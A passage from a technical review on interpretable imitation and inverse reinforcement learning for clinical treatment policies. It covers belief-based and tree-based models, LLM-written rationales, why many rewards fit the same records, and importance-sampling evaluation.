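INTERPOLE, which Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) present in *Explaining by Imitating*, describes decisions through a doctor's beliefs. In the dementia records, a belief $b$ consists of three probabilities: that the patient is functioning normally, has mild impairment or has dementia. Each test result $z_t$ changes it:

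$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(z_t \mid a_t, s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

$T$ describes how the doctor expects the illness to progress, and $O$ how likely the doctor thinks each result is in each condition. The model also gives every action a point $\mu_a$ among the possible beliefs. The closer the current belief is to that point, the more likely the action:

$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}$$

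A larger $\eta$ makes the choice more predictable. The three conditions form the corners of a triangle, and a line across it separates beliefs that lead to a scan from those that don't. A doctor can follow a patient's path across the triangle from visit to visit.

$T$ and $O$ represent what the doctor assumes, so they may differ from the medical facts. Suppose a doctor thinks that a healthy patient is three times as likely as an ill one to test negative. Starting from even odds, two negative results make the doctor 90% confident that the patient is healthy. If the true ratio is only 1.5, the results justify only 69% confidence. In a similar simulation by Hüyük and colleagues, INTERPOLE correctly found that doctors declared patients healthy at about 90% confidence. A method that assumed the doctors' beliefs were accurate put the threshold at about 70%, although it reproduced much the same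 behaviour.

Real records don't contain doctors' beliefs, so nobody can make this check on them, and Hüyük and colleagues don't claim to have identified real intentions. They applied the method to 1,737 people from the dementia study and showed the results to nine clinicians in four countries. All nine preferred the belief paths to the raw history, and seven preferred the boundaries to an inferred reward. These preferences don't show whether the clinicians would have noticed an incorrect boundary.

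### A rule that a neural network rewrites

In contextualized policy recovery, Deuschel and colleagues use a simple rule for each decision but let a neural network rewrite it as the history changes. For a decision such as whether to give antibiotics, the method is

$$\theta_t = g(x_1, a_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad P(a_t = 1 \mid x_t) = \sigma(\theta_{t,0} + \theta_t^\top x_t)$$

The network $g$ takes past measurements and treatments and produces the coefficients $\theta_t$. The rule multiplies today's measurements by these coefficients and adds a constant, the intercept $\theta_{t,0}$. At any single step, the displayed rule does compute the probability, and a doctor can repeat the calculation.

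However, the rule doesn't show how the history led to its coefficients. Deuschel and colleagues tested the method on 4,195 intensive care patients and found that the main influence was whether a patient had received antibiotics at the previous step. This appeared mostly in the intercept, which was positive for patients who had received them and negative for the others. Suppose two patients have the same measurements today, and these contribute nothing either way. With an intercept of 2, the probability of antibiotics is 88%, and with −2 it is 12%. The doctor sees the two intercepts, but neither rule shows that the difference comes from yesterday's prescription. The researchers acknowledge that their design prevents anyone from reading the direct effects of history.

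Reading the whole policy is also impractical. All patients share one rule at the first step, when they have no history, but after that every patient has a new rule at every step. With up to six steps per patient, there are as many as 21,000 rules. The researchers had to cluster and plot them to find patterns, such as doctors being less likely to continue antibiotics, which can harm the kidneys, when creatinine is high. Such a summary is a post hoc explanation, even though each rule is exact.

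This matters most for unfamiliar patients, because the network produces a rule for any history, however rare, and that rule looks as precise as one based on thousands of similar cases. The researchers report better predictions for patients under 20, but the training data contained only 44 observations of them and the test data only nine.

Fixed rules can sometimes replace the network. For the dementia scans, rules fitted separately to each combination of recorded history at each visit were almost as accurate as the network's, and someone could read all the fixed rules in advance.

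### Readable policies meant for use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, built a treatment policy short enough to inspect before use. They selected the hours with mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg from 15,653 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III. For each hour, they looked for very similar patients and counted a treatment as an option if at least 20 of them had received it. They treated hours with several options as decision points, because clinicians had evidently disagreed about what to do.

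The team grouped these points into 19 regions. In each region, reinforcement learning chose among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both, and elsewhere the policy followed usual practice. The whole policy fits in one figure, even with separate versions for three rewards. A doctor can read the recommendation for a region, but it is harder to check why a patient belongs there, because membership depends on a learned similarity measure that combines many variables. The region's average measurements may also describe an unusual patient poorly.

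The researchers inspected the policies and found both plausible and doubtful advice. In one region, patients had slightly low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring measurements. Clinicians often gave them vasopressors, while two of the three policies recommended no treatment, which the researchers considered reasonable. In another region, the policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received a lot of both and needed extra oxygen. Clinicians may have held back to keep fluid out of these patients' lungs.

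In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies also recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been beyond saving. But the policies may have made the same mistake as the sepsis model described earlier, which recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. A doctor who sees this advice in the figure can at least reject it before it affects a patient's care.

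The researchers then read the notes of 50 patients whose treatment had differed from the policy's recommendation. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for specific actions. The researchers therefore could not use the records to settle the disagreements they had found by reading the policy.

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, turn a description of clinicians directly into a recommendation. They fit a decision tree that predicts treatment, so each leaf contains patients whom clinicians treated in similar ways. The new policy allows only the $k$ most common treatments in the leaf and rescales their probabilities:

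$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\hat\mu(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \text{Top-}k(s)} \hat\mu(a' \mid s)} \quad \text{if } a \in \text{Top-}k(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated behaviour policy. If clinicians gave patients in a leaf treatment A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the policy with $k=1$ always chooses A. With $k=2$, it gives A a probability of 62.5% and B 37.5%, and a doctor would choose between them. Another version picks whichever of the $k$ treatments had the best average outcome in that leaf.

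The researchers tested this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. In arthritis, the previous treatment dominated the tree, much as it dominated the intercept in contextualized policy recovery. The researchers therefore used one tree to predict whether a patient would switch treatment and another to predict the new one. A doctor can see in these trees exactly where the previous treatment matters.

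For sepsis, always giving the most common treatment had an estimated value of 74.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 71.6 for the clinicians. The estimate has an effective sample of about 64 out of 2,297 patients, so it is roughly as uncertain as an average over 64 patients. Policies from offline reinforcement learning scored between 67 and 89 but had effective samples of only 2 to 19. High scores on so few patients are weak evidence, since choosing doses at random scored highest, at 97.9, with an effective sample of 1.6. The arthritis comparison was firmer, with an effective sample of 406 and an estimated improvement of 1.8 points on an index of disease activity.

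Other methods also keep a policy close to practice, for instance by penalising rare actions during training, but this one lets a doctor see which treatments the policy allows. However, the most common treatment in a leaf suits its typical patients and may not suit others. If most patients in the same leaf as the man with pneumonia received more fluid, the policy would recommend more fluid for him despite his unrecorded heart failure. It would also discard the decisions of any clinicians who had recognised the danger in similar patients.

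A doctor considering such a policy needs to know where it departs from current practice. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) presents a way to find these departures using prototypes, a small set of patient histories from the training data. The method learns a numerical encoding of each patient's history, measures its similarity to every prototype and uses these similarities to predict what clinicians would do. Researchers can then compare the new policy with current practice for each prototype. They might find, for example, that the two agree except for patients who resemble one woman with kidney failure and a high vasopressor dose. A doctor could look up her record and judge whether the departure makes sense.

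Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, proposes prototypes as a diagnostic tool for finding where two policies differ, which a single overall score can't show. People can read the prototype cases, but not the encoding used to determine which patients are similar. As with the AI Clinician's clusters, a patient who resembles none of the prototypes still has a nearest one.

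### What readability cost in accuracy

The usual measure in these studies is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which clinicians acted than to a random one in which they didn't. A value of 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking.

| Study | Decision predicted | Readable model | Neural network |
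|---|---|---|---|
| Hüyük and colleagues | Brain scan | INTERPOLE, 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Pace and colleagues | Brain scan | POETREE, 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Pace and colleagues | Antibiotics | POETREE, 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Deuschel and colleagues | Brain scan | Contextualized rules, 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Deuschel and colleagues | Antibiotics | Contextualized rules, 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Matsson and colleagues | Arthritis drugs | Combined trees, 0.95 | 0.92 |
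| Matsson and colleagues | Sepsis doses | Single tree, 0.87 | 0.88 |

Within each study, the readable model was at most two percentage points less accurate than the unreadable one, and sometimes it was more accurate. In Matsson's thesis, readable models also performed comparably to unreadable ones on four clinical tasks when they had the latest measurements and a few simple summaries of the patient's history.

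Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Neural networks scored 0.67 for antibiotics in one study and 0.84 in another, so differences in data and training probably explain part of the apparent advantage of contextualized rules over POETREE. When Pace and colleagues ran INTERPOLE on the dementia records, it scored 0.44, which is worse than chance, whereas its developers reported 0.60.

All these figures measure agreement with clinicians, averaged over patients. A small average loss could still be concentrated among unusual patients, just as the readable reward table for hypotension was least faithful at high doses. Zhang and colleagues compared their 19-region policy with current practice rather than with an unreadable policy, so any loss from compressing the policy is unknown.

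### Explanations added afterwards

Some recent sepsis systems use policies that can't be read directly and explain them in other ways. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of explanation. The first uses a separate classifier to rank variables by how well they predict treatment. Blood oxygen ranked first, and ethnicity ranked above systolic blood pressure. A doctor would want to know why ethnicity matters, but the ranking doesn't show which treatment a variable favours.

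The system also displays attention weights, which show how heavily the reinforcement learning model weights each measurement for a particular patient. In one example, most of the weight was on mean arterial pressure while the patient's pressure was low. But two other models can override this one if they predict with enough confidence that the patient needs fluids or vasopressors. When that happens, the weights still describe the reinforcement learning model, even though the system has discarded its choice.

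Finally, a large language model writes a rationale from the patient's state, the chosen action and passages from a sepsis knowledge base. A rationale for a vasopressor might cite low blood pressure and high lactate. The language model's inputs don't include how the other models reached the decision, so the rationale can explain why a doctor might choose that treatment but not why the system did. Kumar and colleagues support the rationales with two sample outputs that they judged clinically sound.

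*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about this limit. A language model trained to imitate clinicians assigns a probability to each of 25 dose combinations. The system draws eight candidates from these probabilities, and a numerical model called the critic selects the one with the highest estimated value, preferring candidates on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. A second language model then writes the rationale, which cannot change the treatment. The researchers say they don't treat this text as an account of the computation.

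The critic can change the recommendation considerably. If the imitating model gives the critic's favourite combination a probability $p$, the chance that the system recommends it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^8$$

A combination that the imitating model would select one time in ten ($p = 0.1$) becomes the recommendation 57% of the time, because of a ranking that the rationale model is not given.

The rationales reflect the patient's measurements. Across 1,000 decisions, they mentioned shock more often when lactate was high and kidney problems more often when creatinine was high. This can help a doctor who sees a large volume of fluid recommended for a patient with stable blood pressure and normal lactate. But the rationales still describe the patient, and the team trained the rationale model on machine-written explanations of treatments that clinicians had given.

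The language model did not clearly improve treatment either. On 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, the policy's estimated value was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for clinicians, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the critic also raised the estimated value when the team replaced the language model with a numerical imitation model, so the gain may not depend on the language model. At a hospital in Beijing, where the team refitted the numerical parts, the estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.17.

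An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the policy to its recommendation. Researchers can test this by changing the input. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor for the man with pneumonia, and the stated reason is his blood pressure of 58 mmHg. If that explanation is faithful, raising the pressure to 75 mmHg should make the recommendation less likely, while changing a measurement that the explanation treats as irrelevant should make little difference. The altered measurements have to remain medically plausible together, since a policy may behave erratically on combinations absent from its training data.

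Researchers can also have the rationale model generate a justification for a treatment that the policy rejected. If that justification is just as convincing, the model's text is no evidence of why the policy chose the other treatment. A more demanding test is to have people read the explanations and then predict what the policy will recommend for new patients.

Deuschel and colleagues ran a related test on simulated decisions whose true coefficients they knew. Their method produced coefficients closer to the true ones than those extracted afterwards from an ordinary neural network by measuring how small changes in each input affected its output. However, if the network had learned the wrong rule, the extracted coefficients could have described it perfectly and still been wrong. A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the network's behaviour, and it has to include unusual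 patients, because an explanation that matches the policy for common patients may not match it for unusual ones.

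## Why the same records fit many rewards

A doctor may read a reward and confirm that it determines the recommendation, but other rewards may explain the same recorded decisions equally well. Some of these lead to the same recommendations as the first reward for every patient. Others do so only for patients like those in the training cohort, and the records aren't enough to determine which reward matches the clinicians' goals. More records from the same cohort don't solve this, because the problem remains even if an analyst knows exactly how often clinicians choose each treatment in each state.

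### Changes that no decision reveals

The simplest change is to add the same number $c$ to the reward at every step. If the course of treatment has no end, this raises every return by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy stays the same. In hospital data, this holds only if treatment doesn't affect the length of stay, because otherwise a bonus for every four-hour step would favour long stays.

Another change, potential-based shaping, adds a term that depends on how the patient's state changes:

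$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. To see why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra terms along a course of treatment, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term for the final state vanishes if the course never ends or if it ends in a state with a potential of zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the patient's first state. No treatment can change that state, so the total reward for every policy changes by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

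Suppose the original reward is +100, given only for survival. Let the potential be 20 when blood pressure is adequate and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The shaped reward adds 19.8 when the pressure becomes adequate and subtracts 20 when it falls again. If it falls one step after recovering, the discounted sum of these two terms is $19.8 - 0.99 \times 20 = 0$. Both rewards lead to the same treatment, but a doctor who read the shaped reward would conclude that clinicians value adequate blood pressure for its own sake, even though the original reward is given only for survival.

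Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also preserves the best policy. Fu and colleagues restate a theorem showing that shaping is the only other change guaranteed to preserve it when the dynamics are unknown.

Shaping becomes a risk to patients when the reward depends only on the state and the action. The extra term then has to average over the possible next states:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

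The probabilities $P$ describe the cohort's dynamics, so the reward now includes a forecast of how those patients respond to each treatment. For patients who respond differently, the forecast is wrong, the potentials no longer cancel, and the reward may favour the wrong treatment.

### One drug and two rewards

In a simple example, clinicians make one decision, whether to give a drug or wait. In the training cohort, the drug restores blood pressure with probability 0.8, and waiting does so with probability 0.3. Reward A gives 10 for restored pressure and −2 for using the drug. Reward B gives 3 for using the drug and 0 for waiting, whatever happens to the pressure. Clinicians choose each option with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its expected reward (the softmax rule). In new patients, the drug restores pressure with probability only 0.4, while waiting still does so with probability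 0.3.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Training cohort, drug | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 | 3 |
| Training cohort, waiting | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0 |
| Probability of giving the drug | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| New patients, drug | 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 | 3 |
| New patients, waiting | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0 |
| Probability of giving the drug | 0.27 | 0.95 |

Both rewards fit the cohort perfectly because the softmax rule depends only on the difference in reward between the two options, which is 3 in each case. For the new patients, reward A is higher for waiting, while reward B is still higher for the drug.

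B comes from averaging A over the cohort's outcomes, which gives expected rewards of 6 and 3, and then subtracting 3 from both. The subtraction alone would do no harm, because the reward would still depend on whether the pressure recovers.

Many other rewards fit as well. If restored pressure is worth $b$ and the drug costs $c$, the cohort's decisions show only that

$$0.5\,b - c = 3$$

A has $b = 10$ and $c = 2$, and B has $b = 0$ and $c = -3$. For the new patients, the drug's advantage over waiting is $0.1b - c$, which equals $3 - 0.4b$ for every reward that fits the cohort. The drug is better than waiting if $b$ is below 7.5 and worse if it is above, but the records do not constrain $b$.

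### How many rewards fit a whole policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, extend this to long courses of treatment. They assume that clinicians apply the softmax rule to long-term value and that an analyst knows the dynamics and the clinicians' policy $\pi$ exactly. The rewards that produce this policy are then

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

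Here $\lambda$ measures how random the clinicians' choices are, and $v$ can be any function of the state. The rewards that fit perfectly are exactly those given by some choice of $v$.

A model the size of the AI Clinician has 750 patient states and 25 actions, so its reward could contain 18,750 numbers, one for each combination of state and action. The probabilities of the 25 actions add up to 1, so the policy provides only 24 independent numbers per state, or 18,000 in total, which leaves 750 of the reward's numbers undetermined. Real records leave even more undetermined, because most combinations of state and action never occur and nobody knows the clinicians' policy exactly.

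If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which only restates how often clinicians chose each action. Reward B has this form, apart from a constant. Anyone could calculate such a reward from a cloned policy without learning anything about the clinicians' goals. Fu and colleagues show that their adversarial method converges to a reward of this form if the reward can depend freely on state and action.

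### Rewards that depend only on the patient's state

To prevent this, Fu and colleagues let the reward depend only on the patient's state, which rules out B. They call a reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. A state-only reward that explains the observed policy is disentangled from all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics link all states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. To prove that their algorithm finds the true reward, they also assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

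In a simulated problem with 16 states and randomly drawn dynamics, the state-only version recovered the true reward. The version that also used actions learned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on it did little better than random choice under new dynamics. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130.3 with the altered body, compared with −58.8 for a policy that imitated the original movements. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the inferred reward carried over only in part.

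In medicine, the first condition is doubtful because doctors also weigh the risks of treatment, which the hypotension table left out. Suppose reward A describes their goals. A state-only reward has no penalty for the drug, so it can fit the cohort only with $b = 6$. The restriction therefore gives a single answer, but it is wrong for the new patients. The drug scores 2.4 and waiting 1.8, so the model gives the drug with probability 0.65, while the doctors would give it with probability 0.27.

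Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the poor transfer that later users of the method often found to unstable training rather than to the theory. In their analysis, transfer requires the matrix $P - I$ to have rank $|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $P$ contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. They show that large, randomly drawn matrices almost always meet this condition. But hospital dynamics are far from random. If discharge and death are both permanent end states, two rows of $P - I$ contain only zeros, and the condition fails.

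### Learning from patients who respond differently

Decisions about patients with different dynamics can narrow the choice of rewards. Suppose an analyst also sees doctors give the drug to 27% of the new patients. This adds a second equation, $0.1b - c = -1$. Together with the first, it gives $b = 10$ and $c = 2$, which is reward A.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two experts' policies determine their shared reward up to a constant if both experts follow the softmax rule and their dynamics or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how this can fail. Both experts' decisions also fit a false reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into that same false one.

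Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that an analyst can check:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

The transition matrices for action $a$ in the two environments are $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$, and the matrix has one row of blocks for each of the $k$ actions. The $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns are the values of all states in both environments. A rank of $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$ means the decisions determine everything except the harmless constant.

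Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes a variable whose next value depends only on its current one. Age is such a variable, since no treatment affects it. An analyst could add any function of age to the reward without changing any decision. Treatment would be no worse, but a reader who saw lower rewards for older patients might conclude that clinicians valued their recovery less, even though the records contain no evidence for this.

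A reward can still transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two experts gives the best policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would rule out no more rewards. In a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent off course, observing four experts under different winds was enough to predict the best behaviour under any other wind, even though the reward remained unidentified.

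### Why small differences are not enough

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. Suppose the drug worked with probability 0.75 rather than 0.8 in a second cohort. Doctors would give it to 92% of those patients under reward A and 95% under reward B. The two cohorts identify the reward in theory, but with 100 patients an analyst could hardly tell these percentages apart. The two rewards would be easy to distinguish in a cohort where the drug worked with probability 0.4.

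Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more extreme example with two environments. In the first, actions have no effect on what happens next, and in the second, one action has a very small effect. The rank condition holds, yet the exact opposite of the true reward explains the experts' behavior in both environments almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions matter, the reversed reward does badly. Similarly, if a treatment hardly changed an outcome in the cohort, doctors' decisions about that treatment would reveal almost nothing about how much they value the outcome.

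Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ by an angle $\theta$, called the second principal angle. It is zero when the rank condition fails. If the experts' decisions fall short of the best possible by at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the inferred reward, then a policy trained on that reward in any new environment falls short under the true reward by at most

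$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. The constants can also make the bound useless. Under the softmax rule it contains the factor $k^{\,2 + 1/(1-\gamma)}$, where $k$ is the number of actions. With 25 dose combinations and $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor alone exceeds $10^{142}$. The bound covers the worst case, and transfer may be much better in practice. In simulated grids, it improved as the two experts' environments became more different. But the theorem gives no usable assurance for a sepsis model of the usual size.

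Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when the size of the rewards is limited, a reward from a single environment transfers approximately to others with very similar dynamics. Without such a limit, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any change in the dynamics, however small, can leave two equally well-fitting rewards as far apart as possible. In the drug example, $b = 400$ and $c = 197$ also fit the cohort. If the drug's success probability fell from 0.8 to 0.79, its advantage would change from 3 to −1, and this reward would favour waiting. Limiting the weights excludes such cases, but the analyst has to choose the limit because the records don't determine it.

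### Hospitals as different environments

Researchers can change the dynamics of a simulation while keeping the goal the same, but hospital records rarely allow such a clean comparison. If the recorded state contained everything relevant, a drug would have the same effect in the same state at every hospital. When the effect differs, the state must omit something, perhaps how ill the patients looked or how closely nurses watched them. Doctors can see some of these things and act on them, but the theorems assume that doctors' decisions depend only on the state.

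Clinicians at two hospitals may also have different goals. Suppose both value restored pressure at 6, but the first attaches no penalty to the drug, while the second attaches a penalty of 1.6 because it has fewer nurses to watch for side effects. If the drug works with probability 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.4 at the second, doctors give it to 95% of patients at the first and 27% at the second. Reward A predicts the same percentages. An analyst who assumed that the hospitals shared a goal would confidently infer A, although it describes neither hospital's goals.

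A third hospital could expose the error. If the drug worked there with probability 0.55, A would predict that 62% of patients receive it, and a clearly different share would show that something in the model is wrong. That difference would not show whether the goals differ, the dynamics are wrong, or the doctors have information that the records lack.

Comparing groups within one hospital, such as patients with and without chronic kidney disease, keeps the staff the same, but doctors may set different targets for the two groups. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert as the environment changes over time, which could happen when a hospital gets a new drug. But guidelines may change at the same time, and doctors' goals may change with them. Observing experts with different discount factors can also identify a reward in theory, but hospitals don't record how much weight a doctor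 gives to later outcomes.

Villin and colleagues' algorithm first asks for demonstrations in every environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information where the reward is still uncertain. In a test with 100 simulated mazes, a version that skipped the first step did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal, because the expert's behaviour there still revealed something about the reward.

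Similarly, in the drug example, only the drug's cost can affect the decision for patients in whom it works no better than waiting. Reward A predicts that 12% of these patients receive the drug, and reward B predicts 95%. Records of patients who respond poorly to a drug may therefore be especially useful for learning what doctors want. Researchers could also describe such patients to doctors in writing and ask whether they would prescribe the drug. That would be much cheaper than finding real ones, though doctors may decide differently on paper than at the bedside.

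### When clinicians do not choose as the model assumes

All these results depend on a model of how goals lead to decisions. Skalse and Abate examine how wrong that model can be before the inferred reward fails. If the aim is only to recover the best policy, the softmax model tolerates many errors, provided clinicians in each state sometimes choose each action and choose the best one most often. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, it tolerates only a wrong estimate of how random the choices are. A model that assumes perfect decisions tolerates no error.

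With any of these models, the wrong dynamics or discount factor can lead to the wrong reward. In a hospital study, the analyst estimates the dynamics and usually picks the discount factor. Suppose doctors value restored pressure at 6 and assign no penalty to the drug. If the analyst underestimates the drug's success probability as 0.5 instead of 0.8, explaining the same decisions requires $0.2b = 3$, or $b = 15$. The table would then look as clear as a correct one but give blood pressure two and a half times its true importance.

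The ambiguity is even greater if the model of decision-making is also unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into decisions. Any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Doctors who reliably restore blood pressure might want to restore it and choose well, or want to keep it low and always choose the worst way of doing so. Watching them in more environments would not show which is true.

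Anyone would reject the second explanation, but because of medical knowledge rather than the records. Other cases are harder to judge, such as unusual care that could reflect either a bad habit or something doctors saw at the bedside.

### Why a short reward is not a truer one

Researchers often keep a reward readable by penalising the number or size of its weights. This selects a single reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve their problem of inferring both a person's reward and their planner, the way they choose actions given that reward, from behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a pair whose program is about as short as the original's. One of the pairs with the shortest programs has a reward of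 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else.

Their theorem is about program length, so it does not directly cover a penalty on weights, but the drug example shows a similar failure. The absolute weights add up to 12 for reward A and 3 for reward B, the smallest total of any combination of $b$ and $c$ that fits the cohort. Because A and B fit the cohort's records equally well, a common sparsity penalty would lead to B, the reward that goes wrong in the new patients.

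Doctors may have only a few goals, and a short list of features can make the reward identifiable, but the list has to contain the right features. Rolland and colleagues simulated a company that decides how much to invest. With 400 states and no restriction, its reward was not identifiable, but knowing that it was a weighted sum of three particular features was enough to recover it exactly. Those were the right features because the researchers had built the simulation from them. In the drug example, a list that contains only blood pressure also gives a unique answer, $b = 6$, but that answer is wrong if the drug has a cost.

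Readability also helps because a doctor can add knowledge that the records lack. A doctor who saw reward B would object that nobody gives this drug for its own sake. That rules out negative values of $c$, so $b$ must be at least 6, and the probability of giving the drug to new patients can be at most 0.65. The correct treatment still depends on whether $b$ is above 7.5, and the doctor may not be sure whether it is.

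### Reporting every reward that fits

Researchers can report every reward that fits the records instead of choosing one. The formula from Cao and colleagues describes the whole set, and medical knowledge can shrink it. In the drug example, suppose doctors agree that the drug has no value in itself and that restored pressure is worth at most 20. For patients like the cohort, every remaining reward leads to giving the drug with probability 0.95. For the new patients, the probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.65. A doctor would then know that the records support a recommendation for the cohort but not for the new patients. A doctor who saw only one reward table would miss this difference. In the hypotension study, the order of the intermediate rewards changed between training runs, but a doctor would see the table from only one run.

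A Bayesian analysis instead reports a probability for each reward. It starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believes beforehand, and updates it with the records. The result shows which rewards are more plausible, but some of that plausibility may come only from the prior. If the analyst considers all values of $b$ between 6 and 12 that fit the records equally likely, the probability that the drug is the better choice for the new patients is 25%. If the range is 6 to 9, the probability is 50%. More records from the same cohort would change neither figure, because all these rewards predict the same decisions there. Researchers who report such a probability should therefore show how it changes with the prior.

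Villin and colleagues calculate a confidence set, a region of reward weights that contains the true weights with high probability. The region is narrower where the demonstrations were more informative. This guarantee holds only if there are enough demonstrations and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. When new dynamics depend on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals, some error remains that more demonstrations can't reduce.

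A set of rewards is harder to read than a single table. Giving a range for each weight can mislead, because the weights depend on one another. In the drug example, $b$ can lie between 6 and 20 and $c$ between 0 and 7, but $b = 20$ fits the records only with $c = 7$. A doctor deciding how to treat one patient may find it more useful to see the range of treatments that the fitting rewards recommend for that patient.

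## Estimating how good a policy would be without using it

Even when doctors agree on a reward, they need to know how well a policy would score on it before the policy influences anyone's care. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from existing records, without using the policy to treat patients. The AI Clinician's reported advantage over clinicians was such an estimate.

A medical record shows the outcome of only the treatment the patient received. If a policy recommends a vasopressor for the man with pneumonia but his doctors gave him fluid, nobody knows how he would have fared on the vasopressor. Researchers have to infer it from other patients, and they have the least evidence when few similar patients received the recommended treatment.

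### Reweighting the patients who received the recommended treatment

Importance sampling uses the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual for patients like them. Suppose 200 patients are in shock, half mildly and half severely, and a policy gives all of them a vasopressor. Clinicians gave it to 20 of the mild patients, of whom 19 survived, and to 80 of the severe ones, of whom 48 survived. Survival among the treated patients was 67%, but this underestimates survival under the policy because most of the treated patients were severely ill. Importance sampling weights each patient by one over the probability of treatment, so each treated mild patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and each treated severe patient 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The estimate is then (5 × 19 + 1.25 × 48)/200, or 77.5%.

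For a longer course of treatment, the weight is a product over all the steps:

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V_{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad \hat V_{WIS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\hat\mu$ the estimated behaviour policy, and $G_i$ the return of patient $i$. The weighted version, $\hat V_{WIS}$, divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns and reduces its variance, but adds some bias. If one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that patient's return.

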